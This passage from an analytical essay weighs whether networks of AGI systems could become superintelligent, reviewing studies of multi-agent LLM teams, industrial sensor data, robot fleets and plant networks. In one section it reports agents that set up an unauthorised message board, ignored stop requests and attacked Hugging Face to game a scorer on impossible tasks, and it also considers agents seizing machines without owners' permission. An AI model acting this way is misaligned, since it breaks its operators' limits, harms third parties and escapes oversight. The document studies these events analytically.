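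They also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This fits the Minecraft and software results, but in Minecraft the single agent scores highly and the steps can't be split, so either could explain the result. On the command-line tasks, single agents scored below the threshold, yet centralised teams still did 19 per cent worse. The statistical support for the threshold also weakens once the analysis accounts for having only six sets of tasks. I therefore don't treat 45 per cent as a universal threshold.

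*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams, using equal numbers of thinking tokens, on questions that require a chain of linked facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director. It reports that single agents consistently matched or beat teams. Each handover between agents risks losing information that the next step needs.

Splitting a task can also save time without improving the result. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of one to five agents 20 small programming jobs and varied how many of the jobs depended on one another. They compared the results with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, n workers can finish it at most

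1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast as one worker. Five agents could at best be 3.6 times as fast when p is 0.9, and 1.2 times as fast when p is 0.2. Teams gained most on the parallel jobs and almost nothing on the most sequential ones, as the law predicts. Even on the parallel jobs the typical speed-up was only about 2.2, significantly below the limit.

The formula also applies to much larger groups. If a tenth of the work on a research problem has to be done step by step, any number of equally fast systems can solve it at most ten times faster than one system. The tens of thousands of experts a superintelligence has to outperform already work in parallel, so a network of AGI systems would need to get most of its lead from thinking faster or better than they do.

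### Adding more agents

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice after reading the others' answers. The researchers measured how often the agents agreed and used the formula for correlated judges to calculate how many independent agents each team was equivalent to.

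On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 debating agents were equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents. On hard arithmetic problems, they were equivalent to 1.8, compared with about 6 when each agent only reconsidered its own answer. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose from about 10 per cent to 26 per cent with debate and 28 per cent with reconsideration alone. Agents improved by reconsidering their answers, with no added benefit from reading one another's.

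Mixing three families of models raised the ceiling from 1.2 to 1.9 on the multiple-choice questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the arithmetic. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) likewise reports that mixed teams keep improving for longer, but that only variety among correct lines of reasoning reliably helps. Mixing can also bring in weaker models. When Kim and colleagues mixed models on the web task, centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model, while debating teams gained 2 points.

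Several studies found that adding agents improves a team's performance only up to a certain size, then reduces it. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that accuracy rose and then fell as the number of agents grew, except on logic and abstract algebra, where it fell from the start. With Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy on those two subjects fell by about 27 per cent between one and eight agents. Kim and colleagues tested up to nine agents and found that teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven. The best size depends on the model and the task, so none of these numbers sets a limit for AGI systems.

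### How teams fail

An error spreads when other agents accept it as fact. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models this using a, the chance that a round of discussion corrects a wrong agent, and b, the chance that it misleads a correct one. If both stay constant, the share of correct agents moves towards a/(a + b), which is 75 per cent when a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. With these values, a group that starts at 50 per cent correct rises to 60 per cent after one round, but a group that starts at 90 per cent falls to 84 per cent. Discussion can therefore help weak agents and harm strong ones, unless the strong ones are also better at defending correct answers. A reliable outside check can also prevent this harm, because it stops agents from replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

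Independent teams have no such check. Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' logs that errors caused 17.2 times as much extra work in these teams as in a single agent, compared with 4.4 times in centralised teams. The effect on results was much smaller. Teams failed roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, depending on the team's structure.

Agents also agree too early. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five copies of a small Llama model debated difficult multiple-choice questions. They unanimously chose a wrong answer on 16.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five copies that answered separately. Unanimity in such a group is therefore poor evidence that its answer is right.

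Agents often fail to share important facts with the agents who need them. In another of these experiments, five agents had to choose among four candidates. All five saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate, and each privately saw two of six other facts that favoured the right one, so they had to pool what they knew to find the right candidate. All five agents mentioned all of their private facts in only 6 per cent of cases. The debating team chose correctly 18 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. A single agent that saw all the facts chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

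A good team structure can reduce this loss. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, single agents overlooked something they had already established in about 16 to 25 per cent of cases. Centralised teams did so in 8.3 per cent of cases, because the lead agent brought the findings together.

Coordination added many turns to each task in the same experiments. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Hybrid teams also misread messages or confused their assignments in 12.4 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 per cent for centralised teams. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns for n agents with the formula 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, which gives 157 turns for ten agents and about 400,000 for a thousand. The formula is based on small teams and is unreliable for a thousand agents, but it shows why a large network can't simply be a small team with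 more members. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent in web development was lowest at around eight agents, after which coordination cancelled out the reduction.

### What agents send each other

Most agents communicate in text. The sender's model writes a message one token at a time, a program adds the message to the receiver's input, and the receiver's model processes it from the beginning. People can read the messages, and any model can understand them. But the receiver gets only what the sender wrote, and writing and reading the messages takes time.

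Shared memory is a common store, such as files or notes, where agents leave results for others to look up. Agents don't have to send every finding to everyone, and later agents can build on earlier work. But agents may act on outdated entries or overwrite each other's changes, as Mieczkowski and colleagues point out. Memory can also change which team size works best. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes teams that learned from one task to the next. Larger teams generally did better, but with Claude Sonnet 4.5 a team of five overtook a team of seven after about the fifth task.

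The third channel passes on the model's internal numbers instead of text. Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. For each token, every layer computes a "key", which the model uses to find relevant earlier text, and a "value", which holds the information it takes from that text. The model stores both in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them.

*Agent Primitives* (2026) describes how one agent can hand this cache to another. The sender fills its cache by reading its material. Software then attaches that cache to the receiver's own, layer by layer, and renumbers the positions so they form one continuous sequence. The receiver continues as if it had read the sender's material itself. This works directly only if both agents run the same model with the same learned parameters.

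The reported benefits vary. *KVMARK* (2026) cites consistently higher accuracy than with text in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and programming. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which the internal channel matched text but never beat it. It also cites an audit by Zhang and Emu, who found that a group's accuracy doesn't show whether the internal message contributed anything. One test is to send the receiver a cache from a different question. If the receiver does equally well, it wasn't using the message. *Draft-KV* (2026) focuses on whether accuracy depends on which cache the receiver gets.

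The gains may be limited because, for two copies of one model, the cache is determined by the text that the sender has read and written. The receiver could rebuild the cache by reading the same text, so transferring it mainly saves time. The transfer can also give the receiver information that isn't in the text if the sender reasons in internal states that it never turns into words, as some experimental models do.

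Different models need a translator because the same numbers mean different things in each. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) trained a small adapter to do this. In early experiments where the two models had different information, it raised the share of exactly correct answers by 23 per cent and was 8.5 times faster than text. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) also translates between models without retraining them, and notes that deployed systems still coordinate only in natural language. Exchange between different models is possible, but it has not yet been shown to work outside the laboratory.

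Copies of one model can exchange internal states most easily, but they tend to make the same mistakes. A network of different models would gain more from exchanging internal states, but would need extra mechanisms to do it.

### From small teams to thousands of AGI systems

A defender of the scenario can object that results from weak agents are a poor guide to how strong ones would perform. Several of the most negative results come from models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far less capable than today's best. An AGI system might notice that it holds a crucial fact and share it, or ask the others what they know.

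However, greater ability doesn't automatically help. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi repeated the pooling task with a somewhat larger model that reasons before it answers. The model solved all 50 cases when it had every fact, but none when the facts were spread across the team, because it kept 94 per cent of its text in private reasoning. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that stronger models agreed even more, so five copies of one reasoning model were worth 1.02 independent agents. Some of this agreement is harmless, because agents that are usually right will usually agree, but it also leaves fewer errors for a group to correct.

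The tasks in these experiments are a more serious limitation than the models. Most take minutes and involve no more material than one agent can read at once, which removes one of the main reasons to divide work. Companies and research institutes outperform individuals on projects that last for years and need more knowledge than one person can hold, but they would probably also look wasteful if they were tested on exam questions.

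It is also harder to compare a group with a single agent at equal compute when the group has thousands of agents. One agent with ten thousand times its usual compute can't usefully think about a single question for ten thousand times as long. It would have to divide the work into many threads, and once those threads used each other's results, it would effectively be a group. At that scale, it would be fairer to compare the group with a larger model that used the same compute, or with the same number of agents working in isolation.

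Small experiments can still test the mechanisms that a large network would depend on. The financial analysis task most resembles such a network because its agents studied different sources. However, they searched public documents for minutes, while a network of factories would have to coordinate over months.

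## Experiments on learning from machine and sensor data

A network of AGI systems that ran factories would receive machine readings that models trained on text lack. The data premise is that learning from those readings would also make the systems better at unrelated work. To test this directly, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, give industrial data to only one of them, and compare the two on chemistry or contract law. The results below instead show how well a model trained on some machines performs on other machines or on similar tasks. The premise requires this kind of transfer, but it also requires transfer to unrelated work.

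### Why developers want more than text

Models are growing faster than the supply of new text worth training them on. Genewein and colleagues call this the data wall and cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. A standard formula for a language model's error (its "loss") shows why larger models alone don't solve the problem:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. A larger model reduces only the middle term, so the last term stays the same unless D grows. Developers can train on the same text again, but according to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), each extra pass helps less, and there is a limit to how much repetition can help in total.

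Industrial data could add to D, but developers can also generate training data with AI models. They can let a model spend extra compute on a problem, keep its best solutions and train the next model on them. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in roughly this way. Careless training on a model's own output can make the next model worse. Even so, Genewein and colleagues think that such methods, together with simulation, may make the data wall a delay rather than a fundamental obstacle. New factory data therefore helps only if models can learn something from it that they don't learn from these cheaper sources.

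### What 63 petabytes contain

A sensor that takes 1,000 two-byte readings a second produces about 63 gigabytes a year, so a million such sensors would produce about 63 petabytes. That is about 5,000 times the size of large public collections of training text, which have reached three trillion tokens, or roughly 12 terabytes at four bytes per token.

Most of the sensor data would be repetition and random noise. Suppose each sensor is on a motor whose speed, load or wear changes noticeably once an hour, and one kilobyte is enough to describe each new state. A year has 8,760 hours, so 8.8 megabytes, or 0.01 per cent of the data, would describe the whole year. The million sensors would then provide 8.8 terabytes of information, less than the text. If there were only a thousand kinds of motor, and motors of the same kind behaved alike, 8.8 gigabytes would cover nearly everything.

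These figures are only assumptions, but real recordings have the same problem. In *FISHER*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) worked with recordings of sound, vibration, voltage and current from machines. They warn that if researchers cut such recordings into short segments and divide them at random between training and testing, a model can score above 99 per cent because the test segments are nearly identical to those it trained on. They therefore kept all segments from one channel of a recording together, in either the training set or the test set.

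They describe industrial data as many small, separate clusters, one for each combination of machine, sensor and working condition. More hours from the same pump add to its cluster but don't connect it to the others. A network would learn more from a new kind of machine, or from a pump that is about to fail, than from another year of normal pumping. Driving data seems similar. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare situations to the training data helped more than adding randomly chosen ones.

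### Models trained on sensor readings

Fan and colleagues compared machine recordings with other training data. They recorded coal grinders, pumps, transformers, water turbines and wind turbines, and kept 4,500 hours after removing duplicates. They then trained the same small model on different sources and tested it on 19 sets of machine data that required detecting anomalies or identifying faults. Music gave better results than general audio, which gave better results than the machine recordings. The highest score, 62.2 per cent, came from 17,000 hours of audio and music combined. Adding the machine recordings to that mixture lowered the score.

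Machine data may have ranked low partly because there was less of it, but that doesn't explain why adding it made the model worse. Fan and colleagues think music and everyday sounds vary more over time, so a model learns more from them. They also note that the model trained only on machine data wasn't far behind, and that more careful data cleaning might make the combination work. Still, the data premise depends on machine data helping with other tasks, whereas this experiment showed other data helping with machine tasks.

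A more encouraging result comes from Datadog, a company that monitors computer systems. In *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) trained five forecasting models with between 4 million and 2.5 billion parameters. The three largest learned from 5.04 trillion data points, of which 42.5 per cent were readings from Datadog's own systems, such as processor use and response times, and the rest were series generated by a program. The training data included no energy, retail, weather or financial data, yet the models ranked above all other general forecasting models on GIFT-Eval, a set of 97 tasks from such fields, and the larger versions did better than the smaller ones.

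This is real transfer between fields, but two details weaken it as evidence for the premise. More than half of the training data did not come from machines, so the artificial series may explain much of the result. The researchers had also used GIFT-Eval's validation data to choose the training mixture and other settings. A second test avoids most of that problem because it used 50 new datasets that earlier models were unlikely to have seen, and the three largest models came first there too. But forecasting server data and forecasting electricity demand are the same kind of task. Even the largest model failed to reproduce part of the pattern in a very long artificial signal, which a well-fitted classical method would have continued accurately.

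Larger forecasting models also improve slowly. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested 21 models on 23 tasks and fitted this formula to the results:

log R = c + α log H − γ log L − β log N log L + q(log L)²

R is the error relative to a simple seasonal forecast, H is how many steps ahead the model predicts, L is how many past readings it receives, and N is its size in millions of parameters. With the fitted values and 4,096 past readings, a model of 2.5 billion parameters has an error only about 9 per cent lower than one of 4 million. A longer history reduces the error only up to about 3,700 readings for the small model and 4,800 for the large one, so a model 625 times the size can use only about 30 per cent more history.

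Those limits apply to the history given to a model for each forecast. Evidence is mixed on whether adding training data helps. In *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), a model trained on 2.5 billion artificial data points generally beat versions trained on 350 million and 700 million, with no sign of the gains levelling off. In *Olivia* (2026), forecasting improved with more data up to a moderate amount and then gradually got worse, perhaps because series from different sources follow different patterns.

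Medical sensors provide the largest volumes of data. *SensorLM* (2025) reports that a model for wearable devices kept improving with more data, but that some versions gained less beyond 12 million hours. *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* (2026) compares the value of raw recordings and recordings labelled by a person. Increasing the raw data about thirteenfold, from 119,000 to 1.6 million hours, reduced the average error by 3.3 to 4.3 per cent. Increasing the number of labelled patients tenfold, from 408 to 4,071, reduced it by 7.6 to 8.2 per cent, about twice as much. Factories have plenty of recordings but few labelled faults, because faults are rare and someone has to find out what caused each one.

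What a model learns from one machine transfers best to similar machines. *YOTOnet* (2026) reports that fault diagnosis on unfamiliar equipment improved steadily as the number of training domains rose from one to four. Another model, described in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026), was right every time under four unfamiliar working conditions in one dataset but only 54 per cent of the time under a fifth. It generally did well when new conditions resembled those in its training data and poorly when speeds or loads were far outside the training range. A factory would benefit from such a model, but if what it learns doesn't transfer to a more heavily loaded gearbox, there is little reason to expect it to transfer to an unrelated field such as contract law.

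### Robots that pool their experience

Robots get more from shared data than sensors do, partly because they act and see the results. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots learned five tasks with a shared model. People first taught the model by demonstrating the tasks and correcting its mistakes. The robots then worked autonomously, while operators marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the objects.

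After a robot failed, software took up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the failure and searched the fleet's successful attempts for the most similar moments. The model then trained more often on what the successful robots had done at those moments. The updated model went back to the whole fleet, so a robot could learn from others' successes at the point where it had failed.

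With the largest fleet for each task, the final models succeeded in 93.3 to 99.2 per cent of attempts on robots that had contributed no training data. When 96 robots learned to package phones, the success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, so failures fell by a factor of about twelve. Connected machines sharing experience so that all of them improve is the part of the network scenario that works today. However, the test robots performed the same tasks the fleet had practised. Each robot worked for a fixed time, so a larger fleet had more data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 96 robots learn more than one robot would from the same number of attempts.

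Other projects tested how performance changes with the amount of data, often using settings unfamiliar to the model. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) and *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) concern robot arms that handle objects. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) and *UniWAM* (2026) add first-person video of people at work. Amazon's *DeepFleet* (2025) predicts the movements of warehouse robots, and Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) covers predicting road traffic and planning a car's route.

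| Project | Training data | Test | Effect of scaling up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GE-Act 2.0* | 300 to 30,000 hours | Handling tasks without task-specific training | Success rose from 17.1% to 44.1%, with no sign of levelling off |
| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* | 3,000 to 20,000 hours, from nine kinds of robot | Real-world handling tasks | Success was still rising |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | 100 to 50,000 hours of people at work | Robot tasks after further robot training | Success rose in proportion to the logarithm of the hours |
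| *UniWAM* | 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, with or without as much human data | Unfamiliar handling tasks | Prediction error fell steadily on a logarithmic scale, and success on real robots improved with it |
| *DeepFleet* | Up to about 5 million robot-hours | Seven warehouse floors left out of training | Larger models made good use of more data |
| *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* | About 500,000 hours of driving | Predicting traffic and planning routes | Performance followed a power law in training compute |

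Performance is still improving with more data, but each further gain takes several times as much. In *GE-Act 2.0*, a hundred times more data added 27 percentage points. A large network could easily collect that much, since a thousand robots in constant use would record 30,000 hours in 30 hours. Variety is harder to get, because a thousand welding robots repeating the same weld would add very little. According to *The Curse of Precision* (2026), the ability to handle new objects and places depends on how many different ones the training included, while precision is largely a separate problem.

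Skills can carry over from one robot to another. *GE-Act 2.0* also covers a second robot with very little data of its own. Six groups of its skills had less than two hours of training each. In five of these groups, the robot never succeeded when the full dataset contained 300 hours but sometimes did when it contained 30,000. Most of the added data came from elsewhere, so data from other robots or skills probably helped.

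Much of the data for robot arms comes from people, however. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) explains that collecting it usually requires someone to steer the robot by hand, which is slow, expensive and limited to a few settings. The project instead used more than 100,000 hours of movements that people recorded with portable devices, without a robot. Because these recordings capture human physical skill, the project's success is little evidence of how useful the logs that factories already produce would be for training.

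### What a log cannot show

Most industrial data is passive, because it records what happened while people or control systems, rather than the learning system, controlled the plant. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a system can learn to make decisions from such data alone. The data can be badly misleading. In an invented example, a plant has as many hot days as normal ones, and its operators turn up the cooling mainly on hot days.

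| | Share of days with high cooling | Faults with low cooling | Faults with high cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal days | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Hot days | 90% | 40% | 20% |

High cooling halves the risk of a fault on both hot days and other days. But nine out of ten days with high cooling are hot, so the log shows faults on 18.2 per cent of days with high cooling and only 7.6 per cent of days with low cooling. A system that learned from this log might conclude that cooling causes faults. If it set the cooling by tossing a coin each morning, it would find faults on 11 per cent of days with high cooling and 22 per cent of days with low cooling, and would correctly conclude that high cooling reduces faults.

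Statisticians write the first quantity as P(fault | high cooling) and the second as P(fault | do(high cooling)). The "do" means that someone set the cooling deliberately. If the log includes the weather, an analyst can correct the error by comparing hot days only with other hot days. If the operators were responding to something no sensor measures, such as a strange noise, the analyst can't detect the mistake from the log alone, and more readings would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

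Data from well-run plants can be especially uninformative. If a controller keeps the temperature at exactly 80 degrees, the log has no record of what happens at 90. To find out, the network would need the owner's permission to try that temperature.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

Automated laboratories can make such trials safely and on purpose. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes the choice of the next experiment as a search for the action a with the highest score:

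score(a) = expected usefulness + η × expected information − λ × cost − κ × risk

The constants η, λ and κ set how much each consideration matters. After the experiment, the system updates its beliefs and chooses again. In a laboratory, it can choose the measurement that would settle a question, which it can't do with a passive log. The best reason to expect new knowledge from machines is that a network that acts can create situations nobody has recorded, and can choose those in which its predictions are weakest.

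*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a small example in which a robot mixed dyes to match a target colour, measured the result and chose the next mixture, with no person involved. It ran six series of 48 experiments in a little over 24 hours, about one every five minutes. A language model matched the targets in fewer attempts than Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing experiments. The model may have had an advantage because its training data included text about colour mixing. If so, text helped with the physical task, as music had helped with machine faults.

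Some laboratory systems use measurements to help choose the next experiment. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes CAMEO, which searches for new inorganic materials, and *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) describes AlphaFlow, which improves multi-step chemical processes. But people choose the goals and the instruments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the evidence from such laboratories "bounded" for this reason, and adds that experts still have to judge whether a procedure makes scientific sense. The reported gains are better dyes, materials and processes, not improvements in the systems' ability to do unrelated work.

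### Forming new concepts and checking them

A defender of the data premise can reply that these systems are too narrow, and that an AGI would find general principles in readings where today's models find only patterns. Genewein and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they have no example of it. They also discuss the abstraction barrier, which would prevent models trained on human concepts from finding such principles. To illustrate it, they imagine a modern model trained on the same amount of text, but with all of it reflecting science before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation.

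That is an intuition rather than an experimental result, and the history of astronomy partly supports the opposite view. Kepler found the laws of planetary motion in Tycho Brahe's observations, and Newton explained them with gravity, without anyone intervening in the planets' motion. But planets are unusually easy to learn from because they follow simple laws with little interference, whereas factory data comes from machines that people constantly adjust, repair and replace.

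Even a system that could form new concepts would have to test them in slow physical experiments, a constraint that Genewein and colleagues call the embodied bottleneck. Faster thinking shortens only part of each experiment. If a cycle consists of five minutes of planning and five minutes of mixing dyes, an AI that plans instantly only doubles its speed. Parallel work helps when experiments are independent, but not when each depends on the result of the last. Twenty successive tests that each age a new material for six months take ten years, however many laboratories are available. A better scientist might need only five tests, which would still take two and a half years.

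Many problems don't require this wait. Software and mathematics, for example, provide results at digital speed, and a network could improve a great deal in those fields without learning from factories. That possibility makes superintelligence more likely, but it doesn't depend on the data premise.

### How far simulation shortens the wait

Simulation is the obvious way to avoid slow experiments. With a good simulator, more compute produces more experience, and a simulated robot can fail a million times without breaking anything. A simulator can also screen ideas before anyone tests them. If it correctly rules out 99 of 100 candidate materials, a laboratory has to make only the remaining one.

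A simulator calculates the consequences of what its builders already know. AlphaZero could learn entirely from simulated games because the rules of chess are complete and exact, but the known rules for how a worn bearing or a new alloy behaves are incomplete or inexact. An AI that searches a flawed simulator for the best design may find one that works only because of the flaw, and only a physical test will reveal the flaw. Genewein and colleagues add that some systems, such as the weather and new organisms, can't be simulated accurately for long.

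Simulation also makes the industrial network less necessary. As simulators improve, a system in a single data centre can learn more about machines without being connected to any. It would still need factories to correct the simulators' errors, but a few well-chosen experiments might do that better than a very large sensor network.

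## Observation of agent networks and industrial networks in use

A network of AI systems could test its ideas in real factories only if its agents worked together without a person directing every step and the factories' owners gave them access. Agent networks in use today provide evidence about whether agents can cooperate this way, and industrial networks about whether owners would grant access.

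### Agents that organised themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several of its models on difficult cybersecurity tasks. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each one to work without contact with other agents or the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them began to communicate on an unauthorised message board. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

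OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks these agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Some of those tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked.

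One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Many of the agents that received them passed on parts of the work. METR randomly sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received work that started with this coordinator. The agents invented signals for claiming, pausing and vetoing work, but they also duplicated each other's efforts, got in each other's way and sometimes ignored requests to stop. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined the attack. Some others read the board and refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical.

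It is much less clear that the group was more capable than its members. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for the others, which a lone agent can't do without ruining its own attempt. But the agents never reached their main goal in the period METR studied, and METR couldn't tell how much coordination helped or distracted them. OpenAI reports that the agents' scores did not improve. The group also pooled the computing power of many separate runs, which may explain the milestones as much as communication does. A single system in charge of the same number of runs could also have sacrificed some of them for risky experiments.

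The agents shared discoveries by exchanging messages, but this didn't change the underlying models, so each agent still had the abilities it started with. One internal research model drove most of the activity, so the agents were largely copies from a single developer, while an industrial network would have to connect systems from competing firms. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes the agents cooperated because they carried this behavior over to tasks meant for one agent.

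METR's figures are approximate, because its three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and depended heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. The test conditions were also unusual, because the agents ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions could make such break-ins more than a hundred times less likely. Even so, without anyone planning it, hundreds of agents divided up work, took orders from one another and pursued a shared project for days.

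The attack gave the agents control of servers, not of factories or power plants. It does suggest that agents might get around the access premise by taking control of machines without the owner's permission. They would probably lose that access soon after the owner noticed. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, two days after the main break-in, and a plant owner could disconnect the network and run the machines by hand. But noticing can take a while. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, during training, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July. To age new alloys for six months at a time, a network would still need owners who cooperated, or who overlooked it for far longer than that.

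### A large network with little to do

MoltBook, the social network where AI agents ignored most of the test questions in Li and colleagues' study, has far more agents but gives them no common problem to solve. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers its first eight months, when 184,909 active agents produced 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 soon after launch and then fell by more than 90%.

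Those totals average almost five comments per post, but about 62 per cent of the comments were on the 0.49 per cent of posts with the most comments. Among the discussions with at least 25 comments that De Marzo and colleagues could examine in full, the longest chain of replies was typically only three comments deep, however many agents joined in.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined the first 40 days in more detail in *Form Without Function*. They found that 91.4 per cent of the agents that wrote posts never returned to their own threads. Of all interactions, 3.3 per cent were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. The first comment typically arrived within a minute, but nearly two-thirds of comments neither supported nor disputed the post they answered.

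MoltBook also has far fewer independent participants than accounts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as a society of more than two million registered agents with no human users in the loop. But De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million of the accounts, or 88 each on average. People also seem to have staged the platform's most famous episodes, in which agents appeared to become conscious or start religions. Ning Li (2026) examined when the agents posted, because they post at regular intervals when left alone and less regularly when a human prompts them. The timing and several other signs pointed overwhelmingly to human involvement.

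When the agents did change their behaviour together, the cause was often a text file containing a checklist, which each agent downloads from MoltBook's server and works through about every 30 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to compare each change to the checklist with what the agents did next. After MoltBook redesigned it in early March, the daily number of posts halved. The agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until it became an explicit step on the list. Whoever edits the file can steer more than 100,000 agents at once, but this is central control and has little to do with agents learning from each other.

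Researchers disagree about whether such learning happens. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, tracked 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that they respond strongly to social rewards and adopt their communities' norms. A study from the University of Maryland and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reported by The Decoder, found that votes and comments had no measurable effect on how agents behaved. Both could be partly right. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that the agents keep no memory between sessions, so an agent might copy the style of the page in front of it and retain nothing. Either way, following a community's norms does not show that agents can solve a problem together.

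The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a shared obstacle, a record that outlasted any single agent, and a lot of compute for reasoning, whereas MoltBook's agents had a checklist. The MoltBook agents probably also ran on weaker models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a common goal, but it fits the results of the controlled experiments, in which teams did best with a shared task and a structure. MoltBook also gives plant owners a reason for caution, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found agents publishing access keys where anyone could read them.

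### How a reading leaves a plant

Industrial networks have clearer purposes than MoltBook, and most of their messages are much simpler. Suppose a sensor measures the temperature of a pump bearing on a scale from 0 to 200 °C. Many sensors report such a reading as an electric current I between 4 and 20 milliamperes, which the controller converts into a temperature T:

T = 200 × (I − 4)/16

A current of 12 milliamperes therefore means 100 °C. The scale starts at 4 milliamperes so that a current of zero reveals a broken wire. The controller checks the temperature many times a second and slows the pump if the bearing gets too hot. It doesn't wait for a distant computer, because a failed connection could then destroy the pump.

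The same reading also travels up through the layers of operational technology, and its form changes on the way.

| Step | Typical means of transport | What arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor to controller | Current on a wire | 12 milliamperes |
| Controller to the operators' screens | Modbus, a simple protocol from 1979 | The number 1000, from a numbered memory location |
| Screens to the plant's database | OPC UA, a newer industrial standard | 100.0 °C, with a time and the name of the pump |
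| Plant to the cloud | MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol | A message with a label such as "plant3/pump7/temperature" |

With MQTT, a central program called a broker forwards each message to every program that has subscribed to the message's label. The market-research firm IoT Analytics counts the standardisation of MQTT in 2014 among the changes that made large industrial networks practical. CoAP, a protocol for devices with very little memory and power, also became a standard that year. An AI system in the cloud could subscribe to the bearing's temperature within minutes if the owner agreed. However, it would often receive averages rather than every reading, and it could not slow the pump.

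### Why owners keep the links narrow

Many plants run decades-old equipment. CISA and its partner agencies point out that such machines often lack standard data formats and the computing capacity that AI needs. Owners also buy from many suppliers, each with its own protocols. A company can add sensors and converters, but only machine by machine, and stopping a production line for the work costs money.

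Owners also deliberately separate the plant's network from the business network. The agencies recommend that the plant push data out to the AI system without giving it persistent access. In the strictest version, a device on the cable lets signals travel only out of the plant. This arrangement fits the data premise quite well, because an AI system can study the plant's whole history from outside. But it prevents the system from testing different settings on the plant.

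If an AI system had permission to change settings, safety interlocks would still limit which ones it could try. An interlock is a separate mechanism that stops a machine when a reading passes a fixed limit, regardless of the controller's commands. If a pump's interlock trips at 120 °C, the network cannot collect data on how the pump runs at 130 °C.

The agencies also advise owners to limit AI control of machines unless a person is in the loop. This would slow a network down considerably. If agents changed one setting a day on each of 30,000 machines, and a person needed two minutes to approve each change, the approvals would take 1,000 hours a day, the work of 125 people on eight-hour shifts. Owners would probably approve routine changes in bulk, so the real figure would be lower, but the network would learn most from unusual changes, which need the most careful checking. The advice isn't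 binding. Where AI does control machines directly, the agencies want thresholds at which a person steps in or the plant returns to conventional automation.

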